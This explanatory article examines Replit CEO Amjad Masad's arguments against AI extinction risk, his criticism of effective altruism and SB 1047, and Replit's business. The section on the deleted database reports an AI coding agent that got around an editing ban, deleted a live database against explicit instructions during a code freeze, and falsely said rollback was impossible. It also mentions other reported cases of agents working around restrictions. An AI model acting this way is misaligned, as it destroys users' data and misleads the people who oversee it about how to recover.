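# Amjad Masad on AI doomers, effective altruism and California's SB 1047

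## Who is Amjad Masad, and what does he want AI to do?

Amjad Masad is the co-founder and chief executive of Replit, an American company whose AI agents write software from requests in plain English. He argues that the case for believing AI will cause human extinction is unsound. He believes a movement tied to effective altruism has brought that case into government policy. He thinks laws based on it, such as California's proposed SB 1047 of 2024, would harm startups and open models.

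"Doomer" is a usually dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and it funds much of the work on AI safety. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight AI model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. SB 1047 was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

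Masad set out his views most fully on 1 August 2024, in a long video interview with Tucker Carlson, the conservative commentator and former Fox News host. California's legislature was then still considering SB 1047. Masad was speaking to a general political audience, not AI researchers, which matters when judging how precisely he worded his points.

### From a browser tool to Replit

Masad grew up in Amman, Jordan, and learned a little programming at seven or eight. In Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, a 2026 interview with the technology journalist Casey Newton, he recalls that the fiddly parts annoyed him even then and that he thought a machine should do them. As a teenager he sold software for managing internet cafés. In 2009, he had the idea of a programming environment that would run in a web browser and that several people could share like a Google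 document. He released an early open-source version in 2011. It went viral, and by his account Codecademy and Udacity, two companies that teach programming online, used it to run their lessons.

He joined Codecademy as a founding engineer that November. He left after two years, then worked at Facebook on the tools its engineers use for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In 2016 he founded Replit with the designer Haya Odeh and the programmer Faris Masad. The name comes from "read–evaluate–print loop", programmers' term for a prompt that runs each line of code as soon as someone types it.

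For years Replit served people who wanted to write code themselves, many of them beginners. They could open a web page and run a program without installing anything. In September 2024, a month after the Carlson interview, the company released Replit Agent. An AI agent carries out a task by taking many steps on its own, such as writing and running code. The user types a sentence, and Replit's agent designs, writes and tests an application, then puts it online.

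The business grew very fast after that. Replit had revenue of $2.8 million in 2024, according to Platformer, and by the summer of 2026 it expected to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) by the end of the year. In March 2026 it raised $400 million at a valuation of $9 billion, three times its valuation six months earlier. Replit says more than 50 million people build on its platform, though many of them have presumably never paid.

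### Computers that extend people

Masad thinks computers should extend people, not replace them. In this view, a good machine lets people do things they couldn't do before and leaves them to decide what is worth doing. Someone could fully share this ideal and still expect AI to go badly wrong, because the ideal is about what computers should do, not a prediction of what they will be able to do.

Masad's favourite example is a chess engine he trained with AI's help. He told Newton that he has always followed AI theory but was never a researcher, and that he could not build a neural network from scratch. He wanted to see whether, with AI doing the technical work, he could train a chess engine that was only a neural network, and he succeeded. Most engines combine a network with conventional programming that searches through possible moves. By his account, his engine has a rating of 1300 on the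 chess site Lichess, and 1700 when it plays against humans. Neither rating is impressive for a chess program, but he wasn't mainly trying to build a strong one. He compared the AI to a "genius intern" that is sloppy, has bad ideas and needs direction, and he expects other people to use AI in this way to work as mathematicians or biologists.

This is also why he dislikes the popular term "vibe coding", which means making software by telling an AI what you want and never reading the code. He says the word "coding" scares off the people he is trying to reach.

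It is hard to say how well the ideal describes Missions, a product that Replit (2026) launched in November. The customer names an outcome, a budget and some limits, and a swarm of agents plans the work, does it and tests the result. Replit used Missions to build DataCat, a system for monitoring its own applications, in two days and on a budget of $3,000. Another example on the company's page, "win our first 10 paying enterprise customers," is much less like programming. The user answers questions such as what counts as a customer and whether a paid trial qualifies, but can leave the agents to work out which industries to go after, which buyers to approach and even which problem to solve for them.

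AI can be said to extend people here because a person still sets the goal, and that is probably true for the founder. But for an employee whose job was to pick the industries and find the buyers, it is hard to see how this differs from being replaced.

Masad told Newton that within three years people will use fewer apps and more agents, which will use the apps for them. He acknowledged that this might sound bad for a company that helps people make apps, but he seems comfortable with the change.

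### From "learn to code" to "don't bother"

Masad has changed his mind about learning to code. In 2020 he wrote on Replit's blog that programming was close to being a solved problem, but that people would still need to learn to code for the foreseeable future, though less and less of it. He later argued that the returns on learning were doubling month over month, because AI let people do more with each bit of knowledge. The hosts of a startup podcast named this "Amjad's Law". In 2024 he was still urging everyone to learn to code.

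Masad changed his mind about learning to code in 2025. He attributes this to new versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which were good enough that he began building things without looking at the code. He then said on TBPN, a technology talk show, that people no longer needed to learn to code. He told Platformer that this was painful because he had spent 15 years trying to make coding easier to learn. He still wanted anyone to be able to make software.

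Many engineers objected that people who could not read code would ship insecure applications and get into trouble. Masad answered that AI could solve any problem it created, for instance with an agent that looks for security holes. The engineers' worry had some basis, since in July 2025 Replit's own agent deleted a customer's database. A year later Masad considered the argument won. He told Newton that most engineers no longer look at the code, and that those at Replit do so only when it is about to go live.

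That last claim calls for some caution, because the engineers he cites are his own, at a company that sells coding agents and has every reason to use them as much as possible. His history does show that he underestimated AI, even though he was more optimistic about it than most. In 2020 he expected people to need some programming for as long as he could foresee, and by his own reckoning that need lasted about five years.

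Replit is now Masad's main example of what he calls the "self-driving company". An internal bot reads the company's documents, databases and code and answers questions about the business. When someone reports a bug, a colleague can tag an AI engineer, which writes a fix and submits it for review. Masad describes a chief executive as "a kind of glorified router", someone who carries information from one person to another, and he wants to automate most of that too. Replit says the amount of code each engineer ships nearly tripled in the first half of 2026 with no loss of quality. Masad told Newton that more code is not always better, but he defends the volume by arguing that a company looking for its next product needs many attempts.

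### Jobs, businesses and basic income

Masad told Carlson in 2024 that technology creates more jobs than it destroys. He opposed universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone whether or not they work, and hoped that AI would let anyone start a business. These views seem to support each other. If AI tools let a person with an idea and no engineers build and sell a product, then starting a company is a natural response to losing a job, and a state payment looks like giving up on people too early.

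Two years later he still expected more jobs overall, but he was blunter about the losses. He told Platformer that there would be more companies, but that they would get smaller "and they will do layoffs — 100% sure". He called it cruel to tell people in their fifties that a skill they had practised for decades was worthless and that they should go back to school. In his opinion, the government is not thinking about this. He said he was not a policy expert, but mentioned an organised training programme as a remedy.

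The forecast depends on how much the average company shrinks and how many more companies there are. If the average company shrinks by half, the number of companies has to more than double before there are any extra jobs. Masad gave no figure for either. Even if the total rises, the new jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones, which he partly concedes when he talks about workers in their fifties. If anyone can found a company, the people who benefit most are those with savings, some appetite for risk and time to fail once or twice.

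Replit's own conduct is mixed evidence on whether AI will reduce employment. Masad expects the company to employ more people in three years than it does now. It takes on young people with no track record, including several 16-year-old interns, which he contrasts with what he understands to be Anthropic's preference for senior staff. But Replit has also cancelled or cut back most of the analytics software it used to buy, because employees could build replacements with agents. It let a contract worth at least a million dollars lapse for the same reason. Masad would not name the suppliers, saying he felt bad for them. Some of the jobs his tools remove will therefore be lost at other companies, even as Replit grows.

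### What he stands to gain

Replit's product depends on large AI models that the company buys from others, which gives Masad a direct commercial interest in how governments treat those models. Anthropic's *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* describes Replit as a customer that uses Claude through Google's cloud service. Replit also offers Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for design work, where Masad rates it above Claude.

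In August 2026 Replit introduced Free Mode, which lets subscribers plan projects and run simple tasks without using up their allowance. It runs only on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Despite its name, Free Mode requires a subscription of $20 or $100 a month, as Emily Forlini (2026) noted in Fortune in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks earlier, and Masad credits the cut with making the offer possible in OpenAI's *Replit expands access to software creation with GPT‑5.6 Luna* (2026). On the same page, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicts an entrepreneurial boom once anyone with internet access can build a startup. Masad hopes for nearly the same thing, and both men's companies sell tools for it.

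The two companies told Forlini that more joint products would follow. Replit's relationship with Anthropic went less smoothly, and by October 2026 it was disputed whether Replit still worked with Anthropic.

Replit benefits when models are cheap, plentiful and easy to swap. Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) describes a system that picks a model for each task by weighing quality, speed and cost. The more models there are to pick from, the less any one supplier can charge. Open-weight models help even when Replit does not use them, because closed suppliers have to compete on price with models that anyone can run. SB 1047 would have placed its duties on the companies that train the largest models, so it would have affected Replit mostly through what its suppliers charged and which models they chose to release.

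The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of SB 1047, owns part of Replit. It led a $4.5 million seed round in 2018, so it had been a shareholder for almost six years when Masad spoke with Carlson. It also joined the $400 million round of March 2026, led by the investment firm Georgian. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Replit on that deal, names it alongside nine other participants. Masad's argument against the bill matched both his company's interest in keeping costs down and the position of one of his oldest backers. That isn't evidence that the firm gave him his opinions. He has wanted since childhood to put programming in everyone's hands, so he would have had his own reasons to dislike the bill.

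## Why does he think the case for AI extinction fails?

In the Carlson interview, Masad set out the doomers' reasoning before he attacked it. The brain is a kind of computer, so a machine can in principle do anything a brain can do. Software is easy to copy, so one machine as clever as a person will soon become millions, and together the copies will be far more powerful than we are. They will then either control us or ignore us and pursue their own ends.

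This is a fair sketch, but it leaves out why people expect the machines to be hostile or indifferent. The usual reason is that developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system the goals they intend. A system could also reach almost any goal more easily if it had more money and computing power and nobody could switch it off. Without these points, someone could accept that machines will outclass us and still expect them to obey.

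Masad mainly disputes the claim that the brain is a computer, though fairly tentatively. In an October 2024 interview for the website Product Hunt, *The personal software revolution* (Friedman, 2024), he said he believed "humans are special" and knew of no technology that could take away the human touch, but added that "maybe we'll get there". He was much surer that AI killing everyone is "the least of our concerns", and said this was why doomers annoyed him. He called himself a "civilizationist", someone who thinks civilisation is precious and easy to lose.

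The tentative premise is hard to reconcile with the confident conclusion. If, for illustration, there is a one in four chance that machines can match brains, and a one in ten chance that extinction follows if they can, the overall chance of extinction is 2.5%. Most people would not rank that last among their worries. To be as relaxed as Masad, you need either a strong argument that machines can't match brains or a separate reason to think that capable machines would be safe.

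### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Masad turns to Roger Penrose, the British mathematical physicist who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in physics, for a strong argument. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that human understanding cannot be a computation. He started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, precise enough for a machine to check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent formal system F that can handle ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G, in the language of arithmetic, that amounts to "F does not prove G".

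Suppose F did prove G. A proof is a finite list of steps that can be checked within F, so F could also prove the statement "F proves G". But G is the statement that F does not prove G. F would then have proved two contradictory statements, and we assumed that it was consistent. So F does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

We have just seen that G is true, and F cannot prove it, so Penrose argues that we can do something F cannot. He applies the same reasoning to every other consistent system of this kind. If a computer doing mathematics is always working through some such system, he concludes, no computer can do everything that a human mathematician can.

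The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave as early as 1960, is that we have shown only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that too, because the reasoning uses only arithmetic. But F cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then combine the two results and prove G. We therefore know more than F can prove only if we know that F is consistent, and Gödel's theorem doesn't establish that it is.

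We have good reasons to believe that the arithmetic in textbooks contains no contradiction. But Penrose needs us to know this about the system that would describe all of a mathematician's reasoning, if there is one. Nobody has written that system down, and it would be too large for anyone to see just by looking that it contained no contradiction. Experts have been wrong about far smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902, while the second volume was going to press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in the system.

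A computer can do the same as we did by adding "F is consistent" to F as a new axiom, since the enlarged system proves G. The enlarged system then has an unprovable sentence of its own, but so would we if our minds were computers. Penrose answered his critics at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), but most logicians and philosophers who work on the question remained unconvinced.

The argument fits today's AI especially badly. Language models produce guesses, contradictions and frequent errors, as people do, so their output isn't limited to what follows from a consistent set of axioms. Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that theorems of this kind limit machines that never make mistakes, but don't establish how intelligent a fallible machine could be.

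### Does the danger depend on the mind being a computer?

The case for extinction risk doesn't depend on Penrose being wrong. It requires machines that are better than us at the things that bring power, such as planning, persuading people and breaking into computers, but they don't have to do these things the way a brain does. Chess programs beat every human player, although nobody has settled how a grandmaster thinks.

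Masad himself expects AI to be able to do a great deal. In April 2025, on a podcast of the venture capital firm Sequoia, he gave his fullest account of what he calls functional AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. According to Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers*, he expects AI to get very good wherever the training data contains plenty of examples or developers can use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means letting a system try a task many times and rewarding it when it succeeds, a method that suits games, mathematics and programming. A functional AGI would do many of today's jobs, either because there is data on them or because they have right answers to train on.

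He calls it functional because he thinks it would not be truly general. It would not learn efficiently in a completely new situation without feedback on how it was doing. Ideas that change how the world works would still have to come from humans.

He still thinks the AI companies will reach their goal of building a system that can do what a remote worker does at a computer. "If I have a remote worker, I'm going to create 100 remote workers," he said. Doomers make the same point about copying, but he welcomes the prospect and assumes he will direct the copies.

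The danger from AI hacking depends little on whether Penrose is right. Hacking meets both of Masad's conditions for AI to become very good at something, because there are many public examples to learn from and an attempted break-in clearly works or fails. Nathan Labenz pressed Masad on this in May 2025 on his AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The Perfect Substrate for AGI, with Replit CEO Amjad Masad*. Masad had said Replit was ready for misbehaving AI because it already fights people who use its servers to mine cryptocurrency or attack other websites. Labenz replied that this holds only if AI gets no better than those people. He asked about a cybersecurity version of "Move 37", the move by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016. Masad said that coding agents had not produced anything like it yet, and that it would be interesting to see.

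Functional AGI gives Masad a better argument than Penrose does. Taking control of the world is a task with no training examples, no chance to practise and no clear sign of success until very late. If AI stays bad at that sort of task, a million copies of a good remote worker might do a lot of damage and still fail to take control. This is reassuring only for as long as the weakness lasts and no human supplies the strategy.

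His own company is gradually reducing this weakness. In 2026 he told Platformer that Replit's agent "has this concept of learning", in that it stores memories and writes new skills to use later. This is a long way from learning as a person does, but customers will pay for agents that learn better.

### Can AI go beyond its data?

In 2024 Masad went further than in the functional AGI account and told Carlson that AI models do nothing beyond their data. He gave Friedman the example of Tesla, which trains its self-driving software on ordinary drivers, so the software learns to drive like them and not like Michael Schumacher, the Formula One champion. "In some ways, AI is the ultimate midwit," he said, using internet slang for a person of middling intelligence.

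His evidence included ARC, a set of puzzles designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but the language models of mid-2024 did badly.

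That evidence held for about four months, until OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the original puzzles in December 2024 with a very large amount of computing, and 75.7% within a tighter limit. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public practice puzzles, but the test used different ones. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder set the next year. New versions may well continue to include tasks that people do easily and AI does not, but that would not make it true that AI only repeats what it has seen.

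A much stronger counterexample has since come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No proof of the hypothesis existed before this one, so none was in the training data.

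By then Masad had given up the strong claim himself. In 2025 he said mathematics in Lean was well suited to reinforcement learning, and he told Labenz he expected "superhuman math geniuses" in fields where a machine can check the answer. That was a good forecast, made about 18 months before the Riemann proof.

His belief that new ideas will stay with humans has held up less well. Alpöge did guide the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but he said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Then in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which calculations are hard even to approximate, along with a version for Lean to check. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses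 a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). It is hard to see why that wouldn't count as a new idea.

None of this shows that AI is about to kill anyone. Lean checks proofs and rejects every faulty step, so a system can fail a million times with little harm and keep the attempt that works. Politics and war have no such checker. Masad had raised this with Labenz, asking whether a system that learned to make a brilliant move in a game could drive a Tesla with the same brilliance. He said he had seen no real evidence of that kind of transfer. The proofs don't settle the matter, and they don't show what goals an AI system will pursue. But they do show that AI can go beyond what people have already written down, which removes one reason not to worry.

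### His forecasts since 2025

Masad distinguishes functional AGI from real AGI, and his predictions can sound contradictory without that distinction. In May 2025 he told Labenz that Claude 3.7, then Anthropic's latest model, "is kind of AGI" because it could take a broad goal, break it into parts, explore a file system and back out of dead ends. But he said it wasn't general, because it couldn't wash the dishes in his kitchen. He also said no new model had really surprised him since GPT-3, released in 2020. He calls himself an accelerationist, someone who wants technology to advance faster, but he thought the current speed was "good enough". He more or less agreed with Labenz that geniuses limited to one field might be easier to control.

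By October he was more pessimistic, saying he was "bearish on true AGI breakthrough because what we built is so useful", Business Insider (2025) reported. He worried that AI companies were in a "local maximum trap", where small improvements to today's models are so profitable that nobody looks for a fundamentally different approach. He said solving general intelligence might not happen "within our lifetimes", but added "Who knows?"

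The following month he debated Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. According to the episode description in a16z's *Amjad Masad & Adam D'Angelo*, D'Angelo expected AI to automate remote work in about five years, and Masad replied that the industry is brute-forcing intelligence without understanding it. One chapter of the talk is titled "Functional AGI" and subtitled "Brute Forcing Your Way to Automation", according to the podcast directory VoiceRank.

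The two men seem to agree more than their billing suggests. Masad had already said that AI would reach the level of a remote worker. They disagree about whether brute force counts as intelligence, and about whether it will replace experts or only beginners. For anyone worried about extinction, only the second disagreement is important, because a system that can do an expert hacker's job is just as dangerous if its makers taught it one training exercise at a time.

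In April 2026 Masad argued that coding models were reaching a plateau, according to the listing for 20VC's *Replit CEO on Why Coding Models Are Plateauing* (2026). A plateau would suit Replit, because customers would have more reason to choose a product for what is built around the model. The Riemann proof of November 2026, which consists of 17 million lines of machine-checked Lean code, counts against a plateau. In an interview on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast that April, he presented AI as empowerment and not as an existential risk, according to a16z's *Replit’s CEO on Vibe Coding, Wealth Building* (2026). A few months after the interview, he predicted to Platformer that AI agents would soon be better at using your web browser than you are.

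Masad has become more confident about what AI will do, but he is no more worried about where it leads. When Labenz asked whether he was seeing early signs of AI running amok on Replit, Masad himself raised the possibility of a catastrophe. "I just don't see it yet," he said, but he would want more spent on safety if agents became capable of really destructive things.

### The deleted database

Masad also told Labenz that Replit's agent had found ways around a ban on editing one important file. He thought this was single-minded and somewhat creative "in a sort of savant dumb way". He also thought such behaviour could, in some cases, destroy a customer's data, as it did two months later.

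The customer was Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who sell subscription business software. He blogged about his experience with Replit on 12 July 2025, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Gizmodo followed his posts day by day. On the seventh day, the agent called its own conduct "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing what he had explicitly told it not to do.

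The next day, when some database queries came back empty, the agent ran a command that deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything, and he wrote on SaaStr that he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

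Lemkin asked about a rollback, which restores a database to an earlier state. The agent told him that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He tried anyway and it worked, as he wrote in a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces.

Lemkin said the agent had "hid and lied about it", but Fortune left open the possibility that the agent didn't know what recovery options it had. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when Lemkin asked it to rate the damage, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes, according to Tom's Hardware. The agent's account is not much help, because a language model that has to explain its behaviour will produce a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with what led to the command.

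Masad wrote on X on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and that his team had worked through the weekend on a fix. Replit began to separate the database that developers experiment on from the one that real customers use. In a blog post, which PulseAugur copied, the company acknowledged that its apps had until then used a single database for both. According to Replit's current documentation, changes made during development don't directly alter live data. Masad also promised better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the code. Replit later released that mode as Plan Mode.

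A lot of this looks like an ordinary engineering fault. Replit let an error-prone program work directly on live data, and a tired human with the same access could have typed the same command. Lemkin ranked the shared database as the biggest problem. Other AI tools have caused similar losses with no reported disobedience. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wiped Alexey Grigorev's database and its backups while moving his servers. Grigorev runs a site for people who work with data. The OECD blamed the loss on overreliance on the tool and too few safeguards.

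Replit's agent could delete the records because the database was shared, but that doesn't explain why it went ahead after eleven warnings. Apparently nothing in Replit's system enforced the freeze, so Lemkin's only protection was his instructions, which failed. The agent's false statement about the rollback could have made the loss permanent. Vanlightly, a software blogger, treats the case mainly as a lesson in what happens after an AI error, and notes that Lemkin got his data back because he went against the agent's advice. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim.

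Both readings are right, but the disobedience is more relevant to extinction. The incident was tiny, and nobody needs to assume that the agent wanted anything or meant any harm. But an AI system did something destructive that its user had clearly forbidden, then gave him false information about how to undo it. The fuller version of the doomers' argument, which Masad left out, predicts failures of this kind, and neither Penrose's argument nor the limits of training data gives any reason not to expect them.

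The companies that make the models then reported more cases. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 2026. Anthropic had also disclosed by then, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

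Replit's remedy was to remove the agent's access to live data, which is sensible and works whether or not the agent follows instructions. This gets harder to do as agents take on bigger jobs. An agent that finds a company's first ten customers has to contact real people, so Replit can't confine it to a test environment.

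## What does he say about effective altruism's influence on AI policy?

Masad told Carlson that a small group of people spread fear of AI from an internet mailing list to Washington. He began with the extropians of the 1990s, who hoped technology would let people live indefinitely and become more than human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young member of their mailing list, set out to build a superhuman AI, then decided it would probably kill everyone. He gathered followers on the blog LessWrong. Masad said effective altruism grew out of that community, its members went to work at the AI companies, and billionaires paid for lobbying in Washington.

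Most of this is right, but the link from LessWrong to effective altruism is too simple.

### Checking the family tree

The extropians' mailing list began in 1991, and Yudkowsky posted there as a teenager later in the decade. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to bring superhuman AI about sooner. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he dropped that assumption, and the institute turned to making AI safe. Masad has this part right, and Yudkowsky has written at length about his own mistake.

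LessWrong followed in 2009. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes rationalism as a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people make good decisions and reach true beliefs. He taught people to reason partly because he thought they would otherwise never take the AI problem seriously.

Effective altruism began separately. Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to Oxford in 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities, which in the early years mostly fought poverty and disease. The two movements soon mixed, partly through Nick Bostrom, another veteran of the extropian list, who ran an Oxford institute on humanity's future where Ord also worked. Masad is right that the movements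 overlap, but wrong to treat effective altruism as an offshoot of Yudkowsky's movement.

The link to the AI companies is well documented. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before he worked in technology. The record of that conversation is 62 pages long, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). This history complicates Masad's account, because the network he accuses of obstructing AI also helped start the companies that build it.

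Critics on the left tell nearly the same history as Masad. Mathur (2026) explains in *P(doom)* that the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for a chain of philosophies that runs from transhumanism and extropianism to rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres has little else in common with Carlson's audience, and in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) describes plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute that would try to influence young progressives entering Congress. Torres blames these ideas for the race to build a "Digital God", while Masad objects that they led to efforts to slow it down. Their agreement on the history is some evidence that the outline is right, although Masad may have picked it up from Torres and Gebru.

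### Pascal's wager

Masad objects to the ideas themselves, arguing that longtermism is a form of Pascal's wager and could justify anything. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French mathematician, argued that you should try to believe in God even if you doubt that he exists, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs whatever you give up by believing.

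Longtermists use very large finite numbers instead. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and a policy raises the odds of survival by one in a million. Multiplying the two gives a million lives saved, so by this arithmetic the policy would be worth adopting even if it killed 100,000 people today. Nobody can measure such a small change in the odds, so people can claim one for almost anything they already wanted to do.

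This description is fair. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Yudkowsky had already named the problem with this kind of calculation "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. Many longtermists also hold that killing or stealing is wrong however large the expected benefit. Critics point to Sam Bankman-Fried, who set out to get rich so that he could give the money away, and defrauded customers of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX of billions of dollars. Torres's *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and uses Bankman-Fried as its first example.

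But you can worry about AI without counting any future people. If there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive is 400 million. A law that cut the risk from 5% to 4.9% would save eight million of them in expectation. Pascal's reasoning goes wrong when the probability is too small to tell from zero, but 5% is far larger than that, and people insure their houses against much less likely disasters.

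Masad can reply that 5% is far too high, but then he is disagreeing about what AI will do, and his objection no longer depends on longtermism.

People on Masad's own side make the same kind of calculation. Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns part of Replit, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, which he called a form of murder. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* points out how much this reasoning has in common with effective altruism. People can use a large enough imagined benefit to justify recklessness as well as a ban.

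### Who else is worried?

Many people who fear AI are not effective altruists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and both began warning about it publicly in 2023. Alexander, a well-known rationalist blogger, also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Alexander was responding not to Masad but to people who think AI companies invented the danger to help their business, though the survey is relevant to both claims.

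People who work on AI safety full time are a much narrower group. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community. He accepts that the insiders who warn about AI are sincere, but he doesn't think their sincerity is a reason for anyone else to believe them.

An argument's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, as Masad partly granted to Carlson, but it does affect how much weight to give people's agreement. If a hundred safety researchers all learned the argument from the same blog, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of a hundred people who reached it separately. That is a fair reason to discount a consensus among rationalists and to pay more attention to Hinton and Bengio.

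### Did effective altruists fire Sam Altman?

Masad also told Carlson that someone from this community had fired Sam Altman. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back within five days. Many people in technology shared Masad's interpretation. That week Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wondered whether the firing was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup" (quoted in Fortune by Roberts, 2023). "Decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down. Chris Lehane, who advised Altman on publicity during the crisis, has insisted that effective altruists were behind the dismissal.

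OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four removed Altman: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* calls McCauley's ties to it deep. Removing Altman took four votes, so it would have failed without Toner and McCauley, but also without Sutskever or D'Angelo. Sutskever, whose complaints started the process, was not known as an effective altruist.

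Masad's claim is therefore half right about who removed Altman. The board's motive is harder to establish. In public, the board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications". Sutskever told staff the next day that the aim was to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity, which sounded to some of them like a dispute about speed. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that the board had acted over "any specific disagreement on safety".

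The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the board's decision to remove Altman resulted from a breakdown in trust between them, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

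That would count heavily against the coup theory if anyone could check it. The departing directors had demanded the inquiry as a condition of leaving, the journalist Ronan Farrow says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. But WilmerHale produced no written report, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary of Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation.

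Better evidence came in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that there was no single cause for Altman's firing but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman testified that he was honest. The jury rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but it did not rule on the board's reasons for firing Altman.

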